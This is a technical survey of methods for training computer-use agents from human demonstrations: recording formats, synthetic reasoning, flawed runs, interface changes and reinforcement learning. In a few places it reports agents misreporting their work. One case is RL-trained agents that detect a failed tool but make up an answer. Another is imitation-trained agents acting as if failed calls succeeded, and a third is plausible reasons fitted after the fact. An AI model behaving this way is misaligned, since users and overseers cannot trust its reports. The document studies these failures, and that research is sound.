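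They describe their data as a superset of what existing agent frameworks need, and say software can convert it into any of those frameworks' formats without loss. This is true of screenshots and cursor positions. But video doesn't contain the accessibility tree, so a team that may want it has to log it during the demonstration.

Even a complete recording needs careful conversion into training steps. In one example, someone draws a circle in the painting program Krita. The first step moves the cursor to the ellipse tool, and the second clicks on it. A language model that wrote comments on each step treated the first as a mistake because the tool had not been selected. The movement was correct, but it looked like an error because it was kept as a separate step from the click.

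It is still unknown whether training on continuous video produces better agents than training on screenshots, a comparison Nayak and colleagues leave to future experiments. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that models judging whether an agent had completed a task worked better with dense video than with one or two screenshots. That result may not carry over to training agents, because judging a task requires a record of everything that happened, while an agent only has to choose its next action. I would keep the video for its flexibility, though training on it has no demonstrated benefit.

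### Imitating raw mouse and keyboard input

An agent can also learn the raw input directly. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained an agent this way to play Minecraft. It used key presses and mouse movements, as a person would, and chose them 20 times a second. Skilled players took about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to make a crafting table. AgentNet's rules would reduce 50 seconds of desktop work to a handful of steps.

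When a game menu was open, the software drew the cursor into the agent's images, because the agent moved the mouse a little at a time and needed to see where it would click. The cursor doesn't give the answer away in this design, since the agent has moved it there itself and the action is only "press the button now". It would give the answer away if the action were "click at (820, 40)".

Few people record their key presses while playing, so most online gameplay videos lack action labels. To create these labels, the team recorded 1,962 hours of play by paid players and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. The model identified key presses in new recordings with 90.6% accuracy. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video for behavioural cloning. This works because a key press has visible effects, and it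 would be much harder with one screenshot every few seconds.

People gave no input in 35% of frames, but early versions of the clone often gave none in more than 95%. The copycat problem may explain this, since the agent could see earlier frames and an idle frame usually follows another idle frame. Baker and colleagues tried keeping all idle frames, removing all of them, and removing only runs of at least three or at least 21. Removing idle frames generally increased the number of items the agent crafted, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters.

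The shortest gaps may be worth keeping because they can be part of an action. In this game, a double click is a press, a frame without a press, and another press. Deleting the middle frame turns it into a single long press.

Some idling came from the way the agent represented its actions. Suppose players in some situation press either A or B, each half the time. A model that decides about each key separately presses each with a probability of one half, so it presses neither in

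$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%$$

of cases, although no player ever did. The team found that such a model often did nothing even when its training data contained no idle frames. A model that chose among combinations of keys did so much less, although the two were about equally good at the game.

With cloning alone, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it needed further training to reach harder goals. Baker and colleagues showed that an agent can learn from raw input, but they did not train another agent on merged steps for comparison. For desktop tasks that consist mainly of clicking and typing, raw input seems a poor choice because the agent has to make hundreds of extra decisions that don't affect the result.

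### Declaring the action before performing it

Merging rules infer a person's action from input that can be ambiguous. On a phone, a finger that stays down briefly and slides a little could be a tap, a long press or a swipe. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the demonstrator choose an action type, such as click, swipe or type, from a floating menu before each step. The recorder then waits for that action and saves its details, such as the tap position or the typed text.

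Fan and colleagues call this "intent-before-action", but choosing "click" doesn't record why the person wants to click. The method should reduce misclassified gestures, and it ensures that every recorded step fits the agent's action list. But the menu adds a decision and at least one tap to every step, so the recording no longer shows how quickly people work or where they naturally hesitate. The menu could also introduce a new leak, because a screenshot that showed it with "swipe" selected would reveal the type of action.

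The paper doesn't compare these recordings with ones made without the menu, so the effect on the agent is unknown. The method makes the most sense where gestures are ambiguous and the pace of work doesn't matter. On a desktop, where the mouse and keyboard already produce distinct signals, the menu would probably slow people down for little benefit.

### Page structure and pixels

A recorder for web tasks can save what the page looks like, its underlying structure, or both. The structure, called the document object model (DOM), lists the page's elements with their text and positions. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues tested what each contributes. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people on 104 small browser tasks, such as filling in a form or booking a flight. Their agent received both the DOM and a small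 image of the page, and was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

Performance fell by 75% without the DOM, and by much less without the image. This result reflects the tasks as much as the two kinds of input. Even when a task used drawn shapes, the DOM listed them, which is often not the case on real websites. The image was only 165 by 220 pixels, and each condition had a single training run.

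Later work weakens the case that agents need page structure. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) reused about 1.3 million of these demonstrations, covering 59 tasks, to train an agent that saw only pixels. The agent performed about as well as people and as agents with access to the DOM, although it trailed the best DOM-based agents on a shopping benchmark. In *CogArena*, giving current agents only the page text, without screenshots, lowered their scores on four tasks by 31% to 53%. Scores fell even where the text contained most of what the agent needed, which suggests that agents also use screenshots to find their way around the page. These agents were not trained on demonstrations of the tasks, so the result doesn't show whether screenshots help agents learn from demonstrations.

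The accessibility tree can be useful even if the agent never sees it. OpenCUA's agents receive only screenshots, but Wang and colleagues trained them on 189,000 examples of on-screen element locations extracted from the recorded trees. The tree also helped annotators check which button a click had hit.

The 2022 demonstrations also show why the recorder should match the software that will run the agent. When Humphreys and colleagues removed a shortcut for entering text, their agent copied people by highlighting text and dragging it into the form. *From Pixels to UI Actions* used software that could not perform that drag, so its demonstrations contained an action its agent could never take. Humphreys and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried actions that select DOM elements directly. They ignored recorded mouse actions that had no equivalent, and the resulting agent did worse than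 their original agent.

Their handling of time was also a compromise. Removing idle steps from the demonstrations gave the best results, and most of the tasks didn't depend on timing. But in a memory game where buttons light up in sequence, the agent scored nothing. It looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed at least one button lighting up.

### Setting up a recorder

A team should save the video, the raw input log and the accessibility tree with timestamps from the same clock, so that it can regenerate the merged steps later. If the agent then has to handle hover menus or slow pages, the team can change the merging rules without asking anyone to repeat a task. The drawback is privacy, since a raw key log can contain passwords. AgentNet's tool uploads data only after the demonstrator has had a chance to review it, and people and a language model then check the recordings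 for private information.

The input log also makes it easy to test for the cursor leak. For each click, software can look up the cursor's position when the paired frame was captured and measure its distance from the click. A rule that always clicks at the cursor's position should score badly on these frames, except where the user clicked the same button repeatedly. If it scores well, the frames were captured too late. A similar test for typing checks whether the first letters of the typed text already appear in the paired frame.

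The missing comparisons would not need new demonstrations. A team with complete recordings could convert the same tasks in two ways, for example with and without wait steps, train the same model on each version and test both agents on live software. *Work2Skill* (2026) provides a useful template by removing key logs, interface annotations or selected images from recordings one at a time, and by testing raw video alone. Its agent writes reusable instructions from the recordings instead of learning a policy, but the same conditions would work for imitation. Some test tasks should depend on the discarded information, since two agents that differ only in how they wait will perform the same on pages that load instantly.

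## Supplying the reasoning that the recording misses

A recorder can save every click and still leave out why the person clicked. Suppose someone opens "budget_v2" instead of "budget_final". The log contains only a double-click at a pair of coordinates. To choose correctly in another folder, an agent needs the reason, which might be the file's date, its contents or a phone call from a manager.

A language agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, so a team can train it on reasons as well as actions. The demonstrator has to supply those reasons, or a second model has to generate them later from the recording.

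### From bare actions to written reasons

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a general model that reads images and text, on about 27,000 trajectories from their AgentNet recorder. The training data included only the tasks, screenshots and actions. The agent completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, and adding more data of this kind helped little.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning for the recorded steps, in three roles. The generator receives the goal, the earlier steps, the recorded action, and screenshots with a red marker where the person clicked and an enlarged view of that spot. It writes an observation of the screen, a thought that reviews earlier steps and plans ahead, and a short description of the action. The reflector compares the screen before and after the action, and checks that the action fits both the screen and the generator's text. The summariser rewrites vague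 goals and scores each trajectory. The three roles together cost about $0.60 per task, compared with roughly $0.90 for the human demonstration.

With the full method, about 27,000 trajectories gave a score of 18.5%, and 7,000 gave 9.8%, more than twice the score from 27,000 bare trajectories. But the method also changed how the agent received its history and added general text and image data to the training mix, so the reasoning accounts for an unknown share of the gain. The paper's ablations are more informative because they use the same base model and change one part of the method at a time.

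| What varied | Versions compared | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Style of reasoning in training | Short; long, with reflection | 11.5%; 15.3% |
| Formats in training | Thought and action only; a mixture with shorter and longer formats | 13.1%; 18.5% |
| What the trained agent writes before acting | Action description; thought and action; observation, thought and action | 16.9%; 18.5%; 17.6% |

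OSWorld has 369 tasks, so if the runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be between 2.5 and 2.8 points. The benefit of mixing formats is about twice the standard error, and the benefit of longer reasoning is one and a half times as large as the standard error. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

The agent lost only 1.6 points when it skipped the thought and wrote a brief description of its action, so it still scored far above 4.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the reasoning rather than from writing it out during the task. Keeping the full thoughts from earlier steps in the agent's history didn't help, and Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in those thoughts distracted the agent.

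### Where the benchmark stands now

All of these scores date from 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results for a corrected version of the benchmark, lists the agent built on Qwen2-VL at 23.1% in July 2025 and the larger OpenCUA-72B at 45.0% that October. Comparing 4.4% with 45.0% would greatly overstate the effect of reasoning, because OpenCUA-72B also started from a larger and newer base model, had more human demonstrations, and learned from 8,000 trajectories that AI agents produced.

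By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on this leaderboard, and the best system built around existing models had reached 90.2%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses stricter scoring and divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

Longer tasks are much harder. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the best agent in the original June tests fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The best result on Steel.dev's undated tracker is 32.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6%, but this score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline.

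The ablation results therefore apply to a small model that is weak by current standards. A stronger base model may gain less from written reasons because it can already plan desktop tasks, or it may make better use of them.

### Reasons written to fit the action

The generator is given the person's action before it writes an explanation. Suppose the person chose "budget_v2" because a manager had phoned to say it was the approved version. The recording includes the click but not the call, so the generator might write that "budget_v2" looks like the most recent file. The guess is reasonable, but it teaches the agent to prefer files with version numbers. In another folder, the agent may open "report_v3" when the user needs "report_final", and give a sensible-sounding reason for doing so.

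Let $h$ be everything the agent receives at a step, $a$ the recorded action and $r$ the written reasoning. Among moments with the same $h$, demonstrators take action $a$ with frequency $\bar\pi(a\mid h)$, and the generator then writes $r$ with probability $q(r\mid h,a)$. An agent that fits this data perfectly writes its reasoning first and then acts on it. Averaged over everything it might write, its chance of taking action $a$ is

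$$\sum_r \pi(r\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid r,h)=\sum_r \bar\pi(a\mid h)\,q(r\mid h,a)=\bar\pi(a\mid h)$$

If a cue the agent can't see leads demonstrators to choose each of two files half the time, an agent trained with written reasons will also choose each file half the time. A perfect clone trained without reasoning would do the same, but without justifying its choice. Written reasons can't correct a mismatch between what the demonstrators and the agent observe. They can only help an agent generalise better from limited data.

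Some of that help may come from the skill of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the reasoning. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude scored 27.1% on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, while the Qwen2-VL agent that learned from its text scored 19.9%. The agent may have learned partly how Claude would approach a desktop task, regardless of what the demonstrator was thinking. That is useful, but it means a higher score isn't evidence that the written reasons were the demonstrator's actual reasons.

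A team can reduce the risk by hiding the recorded action from the writer, who then at least reasons before choosing an action instead of explaining one already chosen. The writer works from the goal, the history and the screen, and the software keeps the text only if the chosen action matches the recorded one. A writer that matches one time in four has a 90% chance of at least one match in eight attempts.

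This filter also lets through lucky guesses. With two files to choose from, a writer without access to the phone call may pick the right one half the time and make up a reason, so the match rate over repeated attempts is worth keeping. If the writer splits its choices or always picks the other file, the recording may lack the cue, and someone should ask the demonstrator. Deleting such steps would be a mistake, because in some of them the demonstrator had information the writer lacked.

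### Asking people for their reasons

Demonstrators know things that no later reader of the recording can recover, so their explanations are worth collecting, and the timing matters. In *AndroTMem*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators explain each step as they went, for a benchmark of 1,069 long phone tasks. The annotator looks at the screenshot, specifies the next action, then writes their reasoning, a summary of the step and any "state anchor", an intermediate result that later steps depend on, such as a price to compare. The platform carries out the action only after the annotator has written these.

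The annotator doesn't yet know whether the action will work, so the outcome can't influence the explanation. But they have already chosen the action and may give a tidier reason than the real one. Shi and colleagues also considered recovering the intermediate results afterwards. They rejected this because people would have to review every trajectory in full again, and software could not yet do it reliably for long tasks.

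The benchmark was used only to evaluate existing agents, so it doesn't show whether human reasons train better agents than synthetic ones, but the results suggest which information is worth recording. As tasks grew longer, agents failed mainly because they lost track of earlier results. Organising an agent's memory around state anchors improved task completion by 5% to 30% compared with replaying the full history or summarising it. A demonstrator's note that "the cheaper hotel costs £84" may therefore help the agent more than a paragraph on why they opened the hotel's page.

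In a think-aloud recording, the demonstrator speaks while working, and software matches the speech to the steps. Someone who says "my manager wants version two" gives a reason that the screen does not show. Speech can also capture doubts and rejected options, which people tend to leave out when they explain a finished task. But talking can slow people down, and they may say little about steps they perform by habit. Some may choose a method because it is easier to explain. The robot study *CIVIL* asked less of its demonstrators, who only had to mark and name the objects that mattered.

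Demonstrators who explain a task afterwards can work at their normal pace, but they forget some of their reasoning. Replaying the video helps them remember, although it also shows them how each choice turned out, so someone who opened three menus before finding a setting may describe the third as the obvious place to look.

Cost is a weaker argument for synthetic reasons than it may seem. AgentNet's annotators completed about ten tasks an hour, or roughly one step every 19 seconds. If writing an explanation took 20 seconds per step, it would roughly double the time per task and add about $0.90 at the project's rates, compared with $0.60 for Claude's text, though the human explanation would be much shorter. A sensible compromise is to have a model explain routine steps and ask the demonstrator for one sentence wherever a model that hasn't been shown the action fails to predict it. The demonstrator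 should be asked soon after the task, while they still remember their reasons.

### Keeping the mistakes

Many projects have accepted only demonstrations without errors. If people made a mistake in 3% of steps, about 57% of tasks with AgentNet's average length of 18.6 steps would be flawless, but only about 30% of 40-step tasks would be. This filter therefore discards a larger share of long tasks. It also removes every example of people noticing and fixing an error, so an agent has nothing to imitate after its own first mistake.

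Wang and colleagues accept flawed runs and use the reflector to find the wrong or redundant steps. Training ignores those steps as targets, but the reasoning for later steps can refer to them. In effect, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\log\pi_\theta(r_t,a_t\mid h_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a step that the reflector rejects and 1 for any other. The history $h_t$ still includes the rejected steps.

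One of their tasks is to insert a table with five rows and two columns into a slide. A demonstrator might enter the numbers the wrong way round, see a table with two rows and five columns, and press undo. Training on every step would teach the agent to swap the numbers, while deleting the whole run would teach it nothing. With the mask, the agent is not trained to predict the swap but is still trained to predict the next step, which contains reasoning that describes the error and the action that undoes it.

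The reflective reasoning style raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3% in the ablation. Wang and colleagues think the agent got better at correcting itself, but the comparison can't confirm this because the new style also added more planning and memory. A cleaner test would use the same style throughout and compare flawless runs with an equal number of flawed ones. Robot experiments give indirect support. In *I3L*, for example, 100 corrections improved policies far more than 100 extra demonstrations did.

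The method also depends on the reflector's accuracy. If it rejects a correct step, the agent loses an example and may learn to treat correct steps as errors. If it misses a wrong step, the generator writes a convincing justification for it, which is probably worse. The label "redundant" is also risky, because a demonstrator who opens a menu just to see what it contains may be gathering information that the agent also needs. A human reviewer should therefore check a sample of both the rejected and the accepted steps.

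Current agents have trouble noticing and repairing errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they used less than 7% of their budget for this. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 15.3% of them, the verdict was wrong or the task was broken. The genuine failures came more often from poor planning or not checking results than from badly executed actions. Both studies show that agents need recovery skills, but neither traces these weaknesses to the agents' training data, so they don't establish that flawed demonstrations would teach those skills.

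Human mistakes can provide only some of the examples of errors that an agent needs, because people and agents fail differently. A person may misread a table but rarely clicks an unresponsive button repeatedly. The agent's own failed attempts are a better source of examples of that kind of error.

### When the writer knows more than the model

Written reasons and answers also contain facts. Suppose a demonstrator answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", and the model has never learned this fact. The example can't teach the model to retrieve a fact it doesn't have, but many such examples can teach it to give a specific answer whether or not it has learned one. This is another observation mismatch, because the demonstrator relies on a memory that the model lacks. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could answer teaches it to withhold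 a correct answer.

The argument predates today's agents. Leo Gao made a version of it in 2021, as did John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it with Google's 2023 model PaLM 2-S. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into short questions and asked the model each one 170 times before fine-tuning, varying the example questions in the prompt and the randomness of the answers. They classed the 36% of facts that the model never got right as unknown.

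They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of facts and tested it on other questions. The table gives its accuracy when they stopped training at the best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes, when it had memorised the whole set.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Questions it reliably knew, best point | Questions it reliably knew, 50 passes |
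|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it had reliably got right before. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In a regression over all the training mixtures, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the dataset that consisted of memorised unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, which fits the idea that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

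Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Their training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and they stopped training at the best point. With the original answers, the model answered every question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% right and 22% wrong overall. Correct answers therefore fell by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%.

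The experiment used one model and short factual questions, but other results are consistent with it. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned on text from a writer with access to retrieved documents became less factual than one trained on text from a writer without them. Giving a human writer a search engine that the model lacks could have the same effect.

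*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two related findings. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in its training data, which supports the argument and helps explain why "I don't know" works as a training answer. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a model that has memorised "Hubbard County" may give that answer to other questions without having learned a general habit of guessing. Both effects could occur together, and both are reasons to limit unfamiliar facts in the training data.

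None of these experiments tested reasoning for computer-use agents, but the same risk could arise there. A strong model may write that a keyboard shortcut opens a hidden panel. A smaller agent trained on this reasoning, but unfamiliar with the program's shortcuts, could learn to state one confidently and press the wrong keys. Reasoning based on what the screen shows is safer because the agent can see the same screen.

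An agent with a browser or a help menu can also look the fact up. Demonstrators who already know a fact should therefore look it up on screen before using it, much as the robot operators had to search for the hidden block on camera.

Before training, a team needs to check the remaining facts against the base model. It can ask the model about each fact several times, but a handful of wrong answers is not enough to call a fact unknown. If the model gets a fact right in 10% of attempts, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail and a 4% chance that thirty will. For facts the model never gets right, the team can either add a step that looks them up or rewrite the text to express uncertainty.

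## Moving the agent to a new interface and training it further

An agent often has to use a different interface from the one used to collect its demonstrations. A team may replace a robot, or a software update may rename a tool. Latency matching and faster execution address timing differences, but a change in what the agent observes or in the form of its commands can also make it fail at a task it has learned well. Further training can adapt the agent to the new interface and remove some of the habits it learned from the old one.

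### A robot with the wrong joint readings

In the calibration experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a robot's left arm takes a test tube from a rack and hands it to the right arm, which inserts it into another rack. The Maniformer team at AgiBot started from correct recordings and added constant errors to the readings of all 14 joints, in batches of 25 demonstrations. The team then trained four policies and ran each one 30 times on a correctly calibrated robot.

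| Training demonstrations | Success in the precise part of the task |
|---|---|
| 100 correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 with errors in the same direction | 66.7% |
| 100 with errors that cancel out on average | 20.0% |
| 100 with errors in the same direction | 26.7% |

The datasets in the second and fourth rows share 75 demonstrations. Correct readings in the other 25 raised success by 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 59). Both datasets contain 100 demonstrations, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

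The recorded actions were changes in joint angle, so the errors affected only the observations. The 25 correct demonstrations paired camera images with the joint readings that the deployed robot would produce. Without those demonstrations, every such pairing was new to the policy. The same problem arises when the errors average to zero. If the readings are 4° too high in half the demonstrations and 4° too low in the other half, no demonstration pairs an image with a correct reading.

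The 75 incorrect demonstrations did no measurable harm when the dataset also included 25 correct ones. The team suggests that the conflicting readings made the policy rely more on its cameras. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two datasets without correct readings also contained conflicts, and the policies trained on them did badly. Those policies must still have used the readings to some extent.

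In the separate test with a miscalibrated robot, all 30 trials failed, so the true success rate was probably below 12%. The team recommends comparing the joint readings with a known posture before every deployment, and keeping some demonstrations that match the deployed robot's calibration when old data come from several calibrations. The evidence comes from one task, with artificial errors in the training data and one training run per dataset. It also doesn't show whether training on varied calibrations would help a policy work on a miscalibrated robot.

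### Renaming a language agent's tools

The software around a language agent, often called a harness, sets the names and descriptions of its tools and the layout of its observations. Developers change these often, usually without intending to change the task.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model with 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices. They trained one version to imitate 6,050 recorded solutions and another by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on 880 new tasks, with a range where they changed one of three tools at a time.

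| Change at test time | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Different keyword for a call's arguments | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Tool name replaced by synonyms | 75.5–81.6% | 87.7–91.7% |
| Tool name replaced by random characters | 60.2–68.4% | 79.2–91.0% |
| Old tool forbidden for the job, new tool available | 40.8–57.1% | 64.3–73.5% |

During training, each name always referred to the same function. A policy that memorises names can therefore fit the data as well as one that reads the descriptions, just as a driving policy can fit its data by watching the brake light. The last row is the hardest test because the old name is still there, and the instruction not to use it appears only in the description.

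This weakness has sources other than task training. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that slightly misspelling tool names without changing the descriptions lowered the tool-selection accuracy of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.1% to 37.1%. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a tool's description hurt another existing model more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered performance by about five points. A team therefore needs to test its own model before deciding which kind of change is safe.

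Imitation also made the agent worse at responding to messages from its tools. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the agent trained by imitation lost 45.3 points of accuracy, while the untrained model lost 8.5 from a much lower starting point. The agent often behaved as if the call had worked. Its training examples contained only successful calls, so it had never needed to change its plan after a tool's reply.

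Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the training examples by rewording tool names, adding error messages and making some tasks impossible. This reduced the loss from 45.3 points to 5.3. It also taught the agent to stop when a necessary tool had failed permanently and had no substitute. The agent recognised 99.6% of these cases, compared with 0.2% after ordinary imitation and 12.2% before any training.

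### Rearranging the tools or the observation

Larger changes to the tools can cause larger losses. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on household tasks in a text game, then merged the 13 tools into five. The call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. An agent trained with one-line tool descriptions lost 47.8 points. Of its attempted calls, 81.2% were invalid, and some used invented names such as `GoToLocation`.

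Another agent was trained with detailed descriptions, a list of the tools available at each moment and a note of what it was carrying. Its score fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%, and less than 5% of its calls were invalid. An agent trained with the list but only short descriptions lost 45.2 points, so the list alone did little to prevent the drop. Agents also benefited more from this extra information if they had it during training than if the researchers added it afterwards.

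Changing only the order of the information an agent sees can lower its success rate. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on small browser tasks. Each observation listed the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions in a fixed order. Reversing that order lowered success from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the correct action in each situation stayed the same. Changing the menu of actions into a list left success almost unchanged, at 86.0%.

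Mu and colleagues describe the result with an exact identity for the average reward $J$, which here includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$J=C-M$$

The ceiling $C$ is the best reward any policy could obtain through the interface, and the mismatch $M$ is what this policy loses by making worse choices. Reversing the original order lowered the policy's reward $J$ from 0.423 to −0.046 and raised $M$ from 0.015 to 0.484. The ceiling was 0.438 both times, so the whole drop in reward came from how the model responded to the new layout.

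A team that tests a new interface without training its existing agent further can reject a good interface. In one experiment, a new interface let the agent make two clicks in one decision. The existing agent did worse with it at first, but after further training it did better than an agent that had received the same amount of extra training with the old interface.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) found a smaller effect with a coding agent whose tools and automatic checks had changed during its training. The agent scored 4.8 points higher on a coding benchmark with the final tools than with the original ones. A similar agent that had trained only with the original tools gained 2.0 points from the same switch. So the new tools helped even an agent that hadn't trained with them, and the first agent probably gained more because it had adapted to them.

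None of these studies trained an agent on human demonstrations. Lv and colleagues' agent imitated solutions produced by a program and a language model, and most of the other agents learned by trial and error. An agent that copies people's tool calls could memorise names in the same way, but these experiments don't show how much performance it would lose.

### Training on more than one format

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied training solves the problem. They rewrote a set of tools in different formats that all allowed the same actions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 tasks, using either the original format alone or a mixture of seven formats. For imitation training, software generated correct sequences of tool calls as demonstrations.

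| Format at test time | Untrained | Imitation, original | Imitation, mixed | Reinforcement learning, original | Reinforcement learning, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| All of a domain's tools merged into one | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| One tool for each class of functions | 66% | 40% | 66% | 71% | 71% |
| Argument names must be looked up first | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

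Training the agent to imitate calls in one format made it much worse at another, lowering success from 66% to 40% with one tool per class. Practice with the original format did little to improve success with the formats that were hardest at the start. Training on a mixture of formats fixed the poor performance on those, but results varied widely when the agent learned by imitation, with success in the original format ranging from 42% to 84% across four runs.

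In a further imitation experiment, the benefit carried over to new combinations of familiar changes (8.8 points) but not to new kinds of change (−2.4 points). The benefit also depended on the tasks, since mixed reinforcement learning raised scores on four existing benchmarks by an average of only 0.03 out of 1, even for formats in the mixture. Like the robot, the agent therefore needs examples from the interface it will use, preferably on the tasks it will do.

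An agent can sometimes be improved without retraining it from scratch. Kim and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter agent extra training with the more informative software, using 20% of the original training budget. Its success rate rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, but an agent trained with that software from the start still scored 6.2 points higher.

### Which habits reinforcement learning removes

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. This discourages demonstrated habits that cause failures, but not habits that have no effect on the reward.

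Many methods also penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy, which after imitation is often the imitated policy. The penalty stops the agent from forgetting useful behaviour. Mu and colleagues use a standard result for the policy that is best under such a penalty. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same situation $s$, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(b\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid s)}\;e^{(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\beta}$$

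where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $Q$ is the long-term value of an action and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose demonstrators clicked a button twice in 80% of recordings, when one click was enough. If the second click has no effect, the two values of $Q$ are equal and the trained agent still clicks twice 80% of the time. If the second click lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the figure falls only to 78%. If it often closes the window and lowers the expected reward by 0.5, the figure falls to about 3%. Without the penalty, training would eventually favour the single click even if the second click lowered the reward only slightly, but a habit with no effect on reward could stay the same or drift either way.

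Some of Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. In the format where the agent must look up argument names, the untrained model tends to guess them. Mixed reinforcement learning raised success to 75% without a penalty, but only to 25% with a small one. The penalty made much less difference in the other formats. When the model first imitated correct calls in the mixed formats, success reached 75% after reinforcement learning with the same penalty, because imitation had already moved the model away from guessing.

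They also varied how the software handled invalid calls in a different training format. When the software rejected them, success reached 49% in the look-up format, which the agent had never practised. When it worked out what the agent meant and carried out the call, success stayed at 8%. In that case the agent isn't penalised for a malformed call, so training doesn't discourage it. But each figure comes from one training run, and a similar setting without the penalty reached only 20%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

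The robot policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025, shows how a reward can penalise slowness. After learning from demonstrations, robots practised tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, and people corrected some of their mistakes. A second model predicted how many steps remained until success, and training favoured actions that led to faster progress than expected. Pauses use up steps, so this training penalises them. The company reported that the procedure more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved failures. Tasks completed per hour depends on both speed and reliability, and some of the gain may come from the corrections, so the result doesn't show how many inherited pauses disappeared.

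In *HybridCUA*, the computer-use agent with shell access needed fewer steps after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. It also succeeded more often, so some of the reduction may reflect fewer long, failed attempts.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a desktop agent from Tencent, also learned by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 52.5% for its base model. Its stated objective gives a reward of 1 if the computer ends in the right state and 0 otherwise, so a useless click doesn't lower the reward unless the agent runs out of steps. A team that wants to remove wasted actions should therefore add a small penalty per action to the reward, and confirm that the agent still makes useful checks.

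Rewarding agents for results can also create new habits. In the study by Lv and colleagues, agents trained by reinforcement learning often detected that a necessary tool had failed but made up an answer anyway. Every task in their training had a solution, so they had never received a reward for stopping.

### AlphaStar and the redundant clicks

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an older example of an agent that may have kept a human habit. It first imitated recordings of human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. Human players often click several times to give the same order, a habit that keeps their hands moving without hurting their play. The recordings store these clicks like any other action.

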